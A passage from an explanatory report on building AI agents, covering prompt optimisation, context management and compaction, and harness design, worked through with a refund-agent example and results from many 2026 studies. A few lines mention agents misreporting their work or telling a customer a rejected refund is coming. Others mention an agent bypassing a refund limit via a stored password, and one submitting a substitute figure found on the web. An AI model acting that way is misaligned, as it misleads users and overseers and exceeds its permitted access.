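The task statement made a much larger difference. To check their method, Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the SWE-bench Lite bug reports as detailed specifications. With these specifications and no instruction file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0 to 70.8 percent, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3 to 46.9. The rewriting model was given the correct solution, though it was told not to reveal it, so an ordinary user could not expect the same gain. Even so, these agents gained more from a precise description of what the code should do than from general advice about the project.

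### Automatic prompt optimisation

A builder can also let a program search for better wording. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts from an existing prompt and runs it on sample tasks. A model reads the trajectories, explains what went wrong and proposes a new prompt, which the program then tests. The program keeps a set of prompts with different strengths, rather than only the one with the best average score, and combines the lessons they contain.

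Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, by 6 percentage points on average and up to 19, with as few as one thirty-fifth as many trial runs. It also beat MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimiser, by more than 10 points. In an example from its software repository, GEPA started with a three-sentence prompt and raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 46.6 to 56.6 percent, using at most 150 scored attempts.

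Later tests help explain such gains. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2 to 90.8 percent, while a prompt improved by hand gained 2 points, too few to be significant. Part of GEPA's gain came from telling the model exactly how to write its answer, so that answers previously marked wrong for their format matched the expected ones. This helps when another program has to read the answer, but it doesn't make the model better at mathematics.

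GEPA's gains also depend on the starting prompt. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) planted a bad rule about rounding in an agent's instructions, and GEPA raised accuracy by 14.4 points by removing it. When the same agent started without the bad rule, GEPA lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on average. This suggests that GEPA is better at repairing a faulty prompt than at improving a sound one, though four runs from each starting point are too few to rule out small gains.

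An optimiser can also fit the prompt too closely to its practice tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA optimised the prompt of an agent for Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first round and 195 after the second, mostly through lessons named after individual tasks. The first round added some details that applied only to those tasks, and the optimised prompt did worse on new ones. Builders who use GEPA should therefore test the optimised prompt on tasks that GEPA did not use.

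### A prompt effect under another name

Berseth's *Agentick* reports one of the largest gains credited to a harness. It scores agents on 37 kinds of grid puzzle, on a scale where 0 matches random moves and 1 matches a purpose-built program. Four small Qwen models scored 3 to 10 times higher with the "Reasoner" harness preset than with the direct preset. Qwen3.5-4B, for instance, rose from 0.023 to 0.228.

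The appendix prints both prompts. The Reasoner preset adds one paragraph to the system prompt, with instructions to reason in two to four sentences and then give the action on the last line. Under the rule for classifying changes, this is a prompt change, because the first difference between the two runs is the wording of an instruction. It also requires a small harness change, since the code has to find the action at the end of a longer reply. The other settings that could matter are the same in both presets; neither shows the model its earlier moves, and both limit the reply to 100 tokens.

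The factor of ten exaggerates the improvement, because the model was barely better than random with the direct preset. The improvement also depended on the model. After Berseth trained Qwen3.5-4B to pick moves directly, using 250,000 examples of good moves, asking it to reason first no longer helped. It scored 0.447 with the direct preset and 0.444 with the Reasoner.

Most of the gain came from a paragraph that anyone could paste into a system prompt. Without the printed prompts, a reader could easily have concluded that these models needed better software around them.

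### The case for prompts, and its limits

The strongest argument for prompts is that some requirements are hard to state in any other form. It is easy to write code that compares an amount with 100, but hard to write code that decides whether a customer's account of a broken kettle is plausible, when an apology is enough or which of two complaints to deal with first. A builder can describe these judgements in a few sentences, perhaps with an example, and leave the model to apply them to cases that nobody foresaw. Trying a new sentence also takes much less work than writing a new tool or retraining a model.

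A prompt edit is easy to make but can have side effects, because adding a sentence may change how the model follows the others. In spring 2026, for instance, a single line in the system prompt lowered Claude Code's scores. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) recommends small tests of specific behaviour, such as whether the agent asks a question when a request is unclear, to catch what an edit has broken. It adds that a model can rewrite its own system prompt until a failing test passes, while the other tests check for damage to other behaviour.

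Advice about writing prompts also transfers poorly between models. When Eliav moved 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message, the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 followed rose by 6.6 percentage points, while the share that Gemini 3.5 Flash followed fell by 8.7 points. With 80 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash did 15 points worse when the rules were in a table than in plain text, but no other model's result changed by more than 2.5 points. A builder who switches models should retest the prompt, even if nobody has edited it.

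Finally, Guo and colleagues argue that a prompt helps phrase a request but can't supply missing knowledge or keep track of a changing situation. A customer might ask for a 60-dollar refund on Monday and another on Thursday for the same kettle. If Thursday's call includes no record of Monday's refund, the agent can carefully follow the rule "refund at most 100 dollars per order" and still pay out 120 dollars in total.

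## Context: what the model sees at each step

If Thursday's call contains no record of Monday's 60-dollar refund, rewording the rule won't stop the second payment. A builder has to change the context layer by writing code that looks up the earlier refund and adds it to the input. Anthropic points out in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that the written prompt is usually only a small part of what the model receives. The company deleted more than 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models.

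### How the input grows

Every call resends the history, so a coding agent's total input can be far larger than its context at any one step. If the agent starts with a 2,000-token prompt and adds 1,500 tokens at every step, its 50th call contains 75,500 input tokens, while all 50 calls together contain about 1.9 million (50 × 2,000 + 1,500 × (50 × 49)/2).

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5's list prices as 5 dollars per million new input tokens and 50 cents per million cached ones. Without caching, the input for the 50 calls would cost 9.69 dollars. If every repeated token comes from the cache, it costs about 1.31 dollars, of which 93 cents is for resending old messages.

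Agents that read long documents fill the window much faster. In *Context engineering*, an Anthropic tutorial, He (2026) had an agent compare eight long reviews of research on ageing. By the fifth call the context held 335,000 tokens, 96 percent of them from the text of the reviews. A model with a 200,000-token window would have had to stop at the fourth call.

### Whether longer inputs make models less accurate

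Cost and the window limit are reason enough to remove old material, but builders also worry that a model uses its input less accurately as the input grows, an effect known as *context rot*. The best-known evidence is *Context Rot* (2025), from Chroma, a company that makes a database for retrieving text. Chroma tested 18 models by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking a question that only this sentence answered. It kept the question and the sentence the same and varied the amount of irrelevant text, so any change in accuracy came from the length. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and fell faster when the question and the answer were less similar.

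Adding even one similar but wrong sentence lowered accuracy, and the drop was larger for longer inputs. For the refund agent, refunds on the customer's other orders would be distractors of this kind.

Chroma's researchers asked models 306 questions about a user's past conversations, giving them either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with the short version. Letting the models reason first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't contain the dates it needed, although they were there.

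Why this happens is unclear. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* gives the common explanation that a model relates every token to every other, so the number of relationships grows with the square of the context's length and the model's attention is spread more thinly. Chroma's experiments did not test this or any other mechanism.

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy as inputs grew, and they did worst when the evidence was near the middle. Chroma had found no notable effect of position, so putting important facts at the beginning or end may help some models but not others.

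In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) had models change every entry in long lists, for example by solving a sum on each line. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got 91 percent of entries right when input and output totaled about 4,000 tokens, and 55 percent at 128,000. At the longest setting, it got 96 percent of the sums right but only 26 percent of the entries in a task on rearranging tables. The researchers switched reasoning off for these tests. Because the output grew with the input, the figures reflect the difficulty of both reading and writing long text.

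*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) provides the main evidence against context rot as an explanation for failing agents. Nine models carried out sequences of dependent operations, such as updating several account balances. With the full history in the context, each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success by about 36 percent. With a shortened history and a carried-over record of the current state, each doubling halved the odds. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and that shortening the context makes it worse.

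That conclusion is too broad. The models were mostly small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and the shortened history left out the models' earlier working, which they may have needed. Chroma's researchers had varied text that was irrelevant to the question. Both results are plausible if models do worse when the context includes useless material or lacks useful material.

Belcak and colleagues ran the most relevant test of stronger models. On seven sets of questions about long documents, they gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol either the whole text or a folder of files to read with shell commands. Reading selectively from the files changed Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by between −0.4 and +40 points compared with reading everything at once, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by between +1 and +31. Some of the gain probably came from the commands themselves, which can search and count more reliably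 than a model reading the text. None of these studies included the strongest models of autumn 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

### Six ways to keep the context small

With *retrieval on demand*, the harness stores material outside the context and gives the model a tool for finding and reading parts of it. In the tests by Belcak and colleagues, most conversations stayed about the same length however long the documents were. But the model may never use the tool. In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a set of written procedures that it could open when needed, and it opened one in only 20 of the 44 runs they could inspect. If the refund agent's model doesn't call its tool for looking up earlier refunds, the customer gets paid twice.

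*Clearing old tool results* is the method that takes the least compute. The harness replaces the text of a result with a short placeholder but keeps the record of the call, so the model can repeat the call to get the text back. In He's example, clearing two of three documents reduced the message list from about 129,000 tokens to 43,000. This works well for reading files but is dangerous for actions. If the harness clears the result of `process_refund`, the remaining record shows that the model requested a refund but not whether it went through, and repeating the call to find out could send the money again. Builders should exempt such tools from clearing.

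*Compaction* can shorten everything, including the conversation and the model's own reasoning, but it loses detail. When He's agent passed 180,000 tokens, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced the history. Of the six facts from the documents that He searched for, the summary contained all three that were central to the task and none of the three obscure figures from the appendices. The builder can ask for particular details in the summary instructions, but only if they know in advance which ones will matter.

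Belcak and colleagues found that the best summaries for continuing a task were briefs for the remaining work, rather than balanced accounts of what had happened. These briefs included the original task almost word for word, what the agent was doing and planned to do next, the conditions for finishing, and any facts or file locations the remaining steps needed. Since no summary can hold everything, they also suggest storing the full history where the agent can search it.

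The agent can also keep *notes in files* while it works. The notes survive both compaction and the end of a session, and the model writes them while the details are still in its context. Anything it doesn't write down is lost, and a note can become outdated. For example, "No refunds on this order yet" becomes wrong if a refund is issued later that day.

For a *fresh start*, the harness ends the session and begins a new one with an empty context and a handover document. This removes clutter, including failed attempts and mistaken assumptions, unless the document includes them. But to continue the work, the model has only that document and whatever it can look up.

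Finally, the main agent can give part of the work to a *helper agent* with its own context. The helper might read 50 pages and return a paragraph. Only that paragraph enters the main agent's context, so the main agent has no direct way to check it against the pages. For example, a helper might read the returns policy and report that kettles are refundable, but leave out an exception for items bought in a sale.

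### What frequent compaction does to results

Belcak and colleagues also tested compaction on long tasks. In the table, SWE-bench Verified has 500 bugs from software projects, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks. Each threshold is the number of tokens at which the harness asked the model for a summary and started a new conversation from it.

| Model and benchmark | Full history | Compaction at 36,000 | Compaction at 12,000 | Compaction after every action |
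|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 73.6% | 68.8% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 88.8% | 84.6% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2% | 50.6% | 48.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.6% | 88.8% | 85.4% | 84.3% |

Compaction after every action did remarkably little harm, given that the model then never saw more than a summary and the result of one action. Chance probably accounts for part of GPT-5.6 Sol's 4.4-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified with a threshold of 36,000 tokens, because more than half of the runs finished before any compaction took place. On FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, every compaction setting lowered the accuracy of both models, by between 1.3 and 3.7 points.

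Compaction doesn't always save money either. Writing summaries uses output tokens, which are the most expensive kind, and each new conversation starts with uncached text. At list prices, compaction lowered Claude Opus 4.5's bill for SWE-bench Verified from $420 to between $296 and $380, but raised GPT-5.6 Sol's from $168 to between $184 and $203. The paper's headline savings of 2.2 to 8.8 times assume that providers charge less for short contexts. Providers' own costs would justify such a discount, but current list prices mostly don't include one.

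Other tests of compaction went worse. Li, Xu and colleagues tried two published methods, ReSum and ACON, with GPT-5.6 Luna on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. The agent solved 15 tasks without them, 14 with ACON and 7 with ReSum. Compaction has also caused measurable losses when agents generate whole software repositories. These studies used different tasks, models and summaries, so they don't show why the results differ, but they do show that a good result with one compaction method is weak evidence that another will work.

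### When Claude needed a fresh start

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in an agent that built applications over several hours, often wrapped up its work too early as the context filled up, apparently because it expected to run out of room. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". The behaviour could persist after compaction, which shortened the history but continued the same session. Starting again with an empty context and a structured handover solved the problem, but it used more tokens, added delays and made the harness more complicated.

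Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped behaving this way. When Anthropic rebuilt the agent around it, the engineer removed the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic published no success rates comparing the two methods, and the account covers only coding agents, but it shows that a new model can do without a method that was essential for its predecessor.

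### Context failures in the refund agent

Suppose the rule for the two kettle requests is "refund at most 100 dollars in total per order", so the agent should refund no more than 40 dollars on Thursday. The context could lead it to refund too much in four ways.

| Failure | What Thursday's call contains | What the trajectory shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The rule and the new request, but nothing about Monday | The agent pays 60 dollars and never mentions an earlier refund |
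| Stale information | An order record from before Monday's payment: "refunded so far: 0" | The agent cites the old figure and pays |
| Contradictory information | An order record with a total of 60 dollars and a summary with a total of 0 | The agent pays on some attempts and refuses on others |
| Buried information | Monday's refund, among hundreds of lines about the customer's other orders | The agent overlooks it, or subtracts a refund that belongs to another order |

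A badly worded prompt can cause the same payment. If the rule is only "refund at most 100 dollars", the model may see Monday's refund, and even mention it to the customer, but still pay another 60 dollars because each payment is below the limit. Adding "in total per order" to the rule fixes this. In the four cases in the table, the rule is already clear, so the builder has to change which facts reach the model.

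If compaction removed Monday's refund from the context, the refund still appears in the trajectory, the full record of the run, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model ignored it. To check whether the model had the refund in its context, the builder needs the exact input to the call that went wrong. Bugs can also remove context. In spring 2026, for example, a bug in Claude Code deleted the model's earlier reasoning from later calls.

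A study described in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) found that as conversations grew, coding agents increasingly reread files, repeated tool calls that had already failed and wrote redundant summaries. These warning signs may mean that an earlier result is no longer in the agent's context, or that it is still there but the model isn't using it.

### ContextEvo: replaying one decision with a different context

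Li, Xu and colleagues built ContextEvo, a program that looks for context failures in an agent's past runs and rewrites the code and instructions that manage the agent's context, without changing the model's weights. A model reads each run in sections and reconstructs what the agent's model received at important decisions. It then compares failed runs with successful ones and classifies suspected faults as missing, degraded, buried or polluted information.

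When this comparison doesn't settle the cause, ContextEvo can apply counterfactual replay to a single decision. It copies that call's exact input and changes only the context, for instance by removing old tool results or adding a short note. It then asks the model for its next action up to five times with each version. For the refund agent, one version would be Thursday's original input and the other would add Monday's refund. Because everything before the decision is identical, later events can't affect the comparison.

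Five samples per input can detect only large effects. If the model pays all five times with the original input and never with the edited one, chance is an unlikely explanation, because five payments distributed at random among the ten samples would all fall on the original side once in 252 cases. Four payments against two would be weak evidence, since a split at least that uneven in the same direction would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The replay also covers only the next action, so it can't show whether the whole task would have succeeded.

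A model then edits the context rules, and the agent runs with the new version. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash after two rounds. ContextEvo learned from only some of the tasks in each benchmark, and the last column shows the results on the rest separately.

| Benchmark | All tasks | Unseen tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench (46 command-line tasks) | 41.7% → 45.3% | 40.4% → 45.0% |
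| DeepSWE (113 programming tasks) | 64.6% → 71.7% | 72.3% → 75.4% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (174 research questions) | 82.2% → 88.5% | 82.7% → 85.7% |

The gains on unseen tasks, which are the fairer test, are small: two more programming tasks out of 65 and three more research questions out of 98, with one attempt at each. The first round lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score on unseen tasks in two of the three benchmarks. The largest improvement came in a different harness, OpenClaw, where GPT-5.6 Luna went from 33 to 79 correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus. OpenClaw had started far behind the other harnesses on these questions, so it had more room to improve.

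The replay step seems to help. When the researchers removed it, the score on unseen command-line tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.3 percent, while the score on the tasks ContextEvo had learned from rose slightly. This is consistent with replay filtering out changes that fit only the familiar tasks, but the comparison included only 26 unseen tasks.

These gains also can't be attributed to the context layer alone. Some of ContextEvo's edits added guidance for the agent, such as finding the authoritative specification before changing any code, which counts as a prompt change under the rule for classifying changes. The researchers did not measure the effects of the two kinds of edit separately.

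ContextEvo used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to develop context rules for command-line tasks, and the rules also helped GPT-5.6 Luna on those tasks. On DeepSWE's programming tasks, however, the same rules reduced the number that GPT-5.6 Luna solved from 15 to 6. A command-line agent may need error messages and the state of running programs, while an agent changing a large codebase has to track the specification's requirements and the tests it still has to run.

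## The harness: tools, environment, state and permissions

Suppose Thursday's call does include Monday's 60-dollar refund, and the model requests another 60 dollars anyway. The code that receives the request then determines whether the customer gets the money. It can pay, refuse or pass the case to a member of staff, and it can record what it did.

### Seven parts

*Agent Harness Engineering*, a survey by Li, Xiao and colleagues, divides the harness into seven parts. The table applies this division to the refund agent.

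| Part | What it covers | A typical flaw | A repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution environment | Where actions run and what they can reach | A test run reaches the live payment system | Give test runs a copy with invented orders |
| Tool interface | How the model finds and calls outside functions | The argument `amount` has no unit, so the model sends 8000 for 80 dollars | Rename it `amount_dollars` and reject values above the order's price |
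| Context management | What the model receives at each call | Compaction drops Monday's refund | Add the order's refund total to every call |
| Lifecycle and orchestration | The control flow and the state it reads and writes | After a crash, nothing shows whether the payment went out | Save each step outside the message list |
| Observability | Records of calls, costs and failures | The log contains only the agent's closing message | Save the exact input and output of every call |
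| Verification | Tests, scoring and the search for causes | Nobody compares the closing message with the payment records | Compare them after each run |
| Governance | Permissions, identity, audits and human oversight | The agent's password allows refunds of any size | Give it only a refund tool with a limit |

These parts don't match the five layers exactly. Context management is its own layer, control flow belongs to the loop, and verification is split between the loop and evaluation. The harness has to do the logging, but logging doesn't change the run, so it counts as evaluation under the rule for classifying changes.

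The number seven is arbitrary. According to *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026), Barbaste and colleagues also found seven parts in eleven coding agents, but their list includes the connection to the model and leaves out logging and verification. The survey's list is useful mainly because it gives logs and permissions their own headings. Li, Xiao and colleagues sorted well over a hundred open-source projects by part and found fewer for logs and permissions than for environments, tools, control flow or testing.

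### Tools

The model receives a tool's name, description and list of arguments, and later the result of using it. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), the harness may clean the output, summarise a long log, save the full record or start a test before the model's next call.

Tool names matter because the model has to reproduce them exactly. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained small models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and then replaced its 13 tools with 5 broader ones. The call `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. Although the system prompt listed the new tools, one model trained with one-line tool descriptions got the format wrong in 81 percent of its calls, often by inventing names such as `GoToLocation`.

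*Error messages* affect whether the model can recover. In that experiment, the reply to a malformed call was "Invalid tool format", with no description of a valid call. A reply listing the five valid names might have helped, though the researchers didn't test one. In the refund agent, "Rejected: 40 dollars can still be refunded on this order" lets the model offer the customer that amount, whereas after "Error 403" it has to guess what to do next.

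*Argument checks* catch mistakes before a tool call runs. If the model gets one digit of an order number wrong, the code can detect that the order belongs to someone other than the verified customer and refuse the call.

Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent, a 2024 coding agent, with the first experimental evidence that the design of the interface between the model and the computer matters. Its developers kept the model fixed, redesigned this interface, and substantially improved the results on SWE-bench. A February 2026 experiment isolated a much smaller part of the interface.

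### Changing only the editing tool

A coding agent needs a way to tell the harness which lines of a file to change. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Bölük, 2026) compared three formats. In the *patch* format, which Codex uses, the model writes a block of changes in OpenAI's own notation. In the *replace* format, which Claude Code uses, the model copies the old text exactly, including every space, then writes the new text. Bölük's own format, *hashline*, labels every line the model reads with a line number and a short tag computed from the line's content. To change line 2, the model refers to `2:f1` and writes only the new text. If the file has changed since the model read it, the tag no longer matches and the harness rejects the edit.

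Bölük planted small bugs in files from React, a widely used software library, and had each model attempt 180 repairs three times with each format. (The number of models is 15 in the title but 16 in the text.) Patch was the worst format for nearly every model, and hashline matched or beat replace for most. Grok Code Fast 1 rose from 6.7 percent with patch to 68.3 percent with hashline. With patch, about half of Grok 4's edits failed because of format alone. The experiment cost about 300 dollars.

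The tenfold gain comes from the most favourable case, in which the model had started with a notation designed for another company's models. For Gemini 3 Flash, hashline was 5 points better than the best alternative. The tasks also required very little thought, since the bugs were slips such as a swapped operator, and the description named the function and the repair. An agent that has to find the cause of a bug in a large project can fail in many other ways, so a better editing tool would probably remove a smaller share of its failures. Finally, hashline changes the tool, its description and how files are presented to the model, so the experiment measured their combined effect.

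The best edit format also depends on the model. Bölük cites tests from Aider, another coding agent, in which changing the format raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 26 to 59 percent. GPT-3.5 scored only 19 percent with the same format because it often failed to produce valid edits. A builder who switches models should therefore retest the editing tool as well as the prompt.

### The environment and stored state

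The execution environment is the machine, files, programs and network connections that the agent's actions reach. Faults in it can look like mistakes by the model. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on reproducing the results of scientific papers from the papers' own code. In one task, the input folder was empty because its links pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a figure from a different experimental condition. Claude Opus 4.6 found that the links pointed to another run's folder, deleted them and made new ones.

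In two other harnesses, the same task crashed because the path to the working folder exceeded a 108-byte operating system limit. GPT-5.4 found the cause both times. Claude Opus 4.6 also found it in Claude Code and calculated the right answer, but the 45-minute time limit expired before the harness collected the answer. Before starting the agent, a builder can prevent such failures with a short script that opens an input file and runs a small program in the agent's working folder.

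The environment also limits the damage an agent can do. Builders usually run coding agents in a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of a computer where programs can reach only what the builder allows. The refund agent needs connections only to the order records, the payment system and the e-mail service.

*Stored state* is whatever survives outside the message list, such as files, database rows and saved progress. *AI Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that a coding agent with no stored knowledge of a project rediscovers the same facts in every run and repairs the wrong part of the program. The paper proposes testing this with harnesses at several levels. The lowest level has no tool registry, project memory or verification procedure, and each higher level adds one of these, while the grading of outcomes stays the same.

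For an agent that moves money, stored state also has to survive a broken connection. Suppose the payment system issues the refund but the connection fails before the harness receives the result. If the harness tries again, the customer gets paid twice. The usual fix is for the harness to save a unique number for the refund before sending the request and to send the same number with every retry, so that the payment system can recognise a duplicate.

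### Logs

Logs let a builder reconstruct a run. The harness should write them, because the model's own account of what it did may be wrong. A useful log for the refund agent contains the exact input to each call, the amount the model requested, the amount the payment system paid, any rule that blocked a request, and the versions of the prompt and the tools.

A common flaw is to save only what the model saw. If the harness shortens a 10,000-line test log to 50 lines to save context, it should still store the full log. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured how much such detail helps with repairs. They had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite the program around a model that classifies texts, and varied what the agent could read about earlier versions.

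| Available records of earlier versions | Median accuracy of new versions | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full logs | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The summaries added almost nothing. The test covered one kind of task, and another model read the logs, but the gap is large enough that keeping only a summary of each run seems risky.

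### The same limit in the prompt and in the tool

By de Macedo's definition, software counts as an agent harness only if it includes control mechanisms such as limits, verification or deterministic actions, as well as a loop, tools and context management. The refund limit shows what such a mechanism adds. As a sentence in the prompt, "refund at most 100 dollars in total per order" makes a larger payment unlikely. The function below makes it impossible through this tool:

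```
def process_refund(order_id, amount_dollars):
    with lock(order_id):
        if not identity_verified(order_id):
            return "Rejected: check the customer's identity first."
        left = 100 - already_refunded(order_id)
        if not 0 < amount_dollars <= left:
            return f"Rejected: {left} dollars can still be refunded."
        return pay(order_id, amount_dollars)
```

A request for 140 dollars gets the same rejection every time, however the customer worded their message. The lock makes a second request for the same order wait until the first has finished, so two simultaneous requests can't both pass the check. The model will still sometimes request too much, but those requests will be rejected before any money leaves the account.

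That guarantee holds only if the function is the agent's only route to the payment system. If the agent also has a command line and can read a file containing the payment password, it can bypass the check, so removing the password from the environment is as important as writing the limit.

The check also compares only numbers and records. It can't verify that the kettle was broken, so it allows an 80-dollar refund to a customer who invented the damage. It also allows a refund on the wrong order when a verified customer has two. It does nothing when the model wrongly turns a customer away, because no call reaches the function, and it can't stop the model from telling a customer that 140 dollars are on the way after the check has rejected the refund. The sentence in the prompt is still worth keeping for these reasons.

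A bug in the code repeats as reliably as a correct rejection. If the function sends dollars to a payment system that expects cents, every 80-dollar refund pays 80 cents. But one test reveals that bug, while showing that a model reliably follows a written rule takes hundreds of tests.

Rejecting a wrong payment makes the failure less severe but leaves the task unfinished. The outcome then depends on how the model responds to the error message and whether the loop allows another attempt.

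### How a harness changes the way a model works

Permissions restrict a model's actions, but a harness can also change which actions the model chooses. Nadgir and colleagues ran the same models in several harnesses on the 39 tasks of CORE-Bench v1.1. Some tasks include questions about a chart, which the agent can answer by displaying the chart and having a model read the image, or by using the numbers that the code prints. The table compares each model in its maker's harness (Claude Code or Codex) with the same model in CORE-Agent, an open-source harness.

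| Model | Read an image, maker's harness | Read an image, CORE-Agent | Accuracy, maker's harness | Accuracy, CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 62% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 31% | 92.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 56% | 94.9% | 51.3% |

The two Claude models had reasoning switched on in Claude Code and off in CORE-Agent, so the harness wasn't the only difference between their runs. Both of GPT-5.4's accuracy figures come from runs with medium reasoning, so that setting can't explain the 44-point gap between them.

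Claude Opus 4.6 read images in 31 percent of its CORE-Agent runs and solved every task, so reading images wasn't harmful in itself. Answers read from an image were right 93 percent of the time when the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code and looked for an image instead. CORE-Agent led models to give up on the code and look for an image more often.

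The harnesses also differed in how agents dealt with broken code. Agents in Codex repaired the original program 82 percent of the time, while those in CORE-Agent did so 49 percent of the time and otherwise tended to rewrite it. Repairs led to a correct answer in 95 percent of cases and rewrites in 68 percent. The gap was as wide on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred, so differences in task difficulty don't fully explain it. But some agents may have rewritten a program only after failing to repair it.

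Equal averages can hide such differences. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 percent in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, another open-source harness, but the two runs had different outcomes on 12 of the 39 tasks. The model was run only once in each harness, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation between attempts.

Other comparisons found a much smaller effect on success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. A builder who compares harnesses only by success rate could miss this larger difference.

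### Improving a harness by search

Builders usually improve a harness by hand, one failure at a time. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, writes that a harness "tightens every time the agent slips". Meta-Harness, the system that Lee and colleagues used to test the value of logs, automates this work. A coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, looks through a folder with the code, scores and logs of all earlier versions, forms a hypothesis about why they failed, and writes a new version. A program then tests that version and adds the results to the folder. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. One test can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, and in the most demanding setting the coding agent read a median of 82 files per round.

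| Task | Comparison | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting texts (GPT-OSS-120B) | 40.9% with the best hand-designed system | 48.6% |
| Olympiad-level mathematics (average of five models) | 34.1% without worked examples, 37.5% with a standard search for them | 38.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 74.7% with Terminus-KIRA, one of its starting points | 76.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 35.5% with Goose, the next best | 37.6% |

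The result on classifying texts is the most convincing. Lee and colleagues measured it on texts that the search hadn't used, and the new harness needed less than a quarter of the context of the hand-designed one. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks, so some of the small gain may not carry over to new ones. The Meta-Harness paper lists a higher score there for one hand-built harness, ForgeCode, which reached 81.8 percent with Claude Opus 4.6, although Li, Xiao and colleagues write that Meta-Harness beat every hand-built harness. Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce ForgeCode's score from its public code.

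In the first two tasks, the search mainly changed which examples and records the model received, which counts as context under the classification rule. On Terminal-Bench, the coding agent's first two versions each combined a code repair with the same prompt edit, and both did worse than before. The agent guessed that the prompt edit had caused the drop, tested the code changes separately, and then moved to a safer addition, which became the best version of that run.

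Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tested whether such a search lets a model solve new tasks or only makes it solve the same ones more often. On LawBench, where a model predicts criminal charges from case descriptions, Meta-Harness raised the average success rate of the small model GPT-OSS-20B by 25 points. About 21 of those points came from tasks the model had already solved at least once in 64 attempts with the basic harness. With its improved harness, the small model beat GPT-OSS-120B in a basic harness by 16 points on single attempts. But over 64 attempts, the larger model solved 60 of the 100 tasks at least once, while the small model solved 56.

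That is a good result for someone who wants an agent to succeed every time, because more frequent success on tasks within the model's reach raises pass^k. It also means that a better harness often can't make up for the lack of a better model on the hardest tasks. Exceptions occur when the harness controls access to information. One question required two searches, and the basic harness reworded the question for the second. It never found the article it needed in 128 attempts. The improved harness searched for a name from the first search's results, found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

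### Training a model with its harness

A company that trains its own model can also adapt it to the harness. Kim, Choi and colleagues gave their small models three versions of ALFWorld's harness. The sparse version had one-line tool descriptions. The middle version also listed the valid tools at every step, and the rich version added detailed descriptions and a note of what the agent was carrying. The versions differ in their prompts and context, although the paper calls all of these differences harness design.

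After reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter model in the rich harness beat a 7-billion-parameter model in the sparse harness by 14 points. Adding the information only after training helped much less. In one comparison, a model trained in the sparse harness and then moved to the rich one scored 22.5 points below a model that used the rich one throughout.

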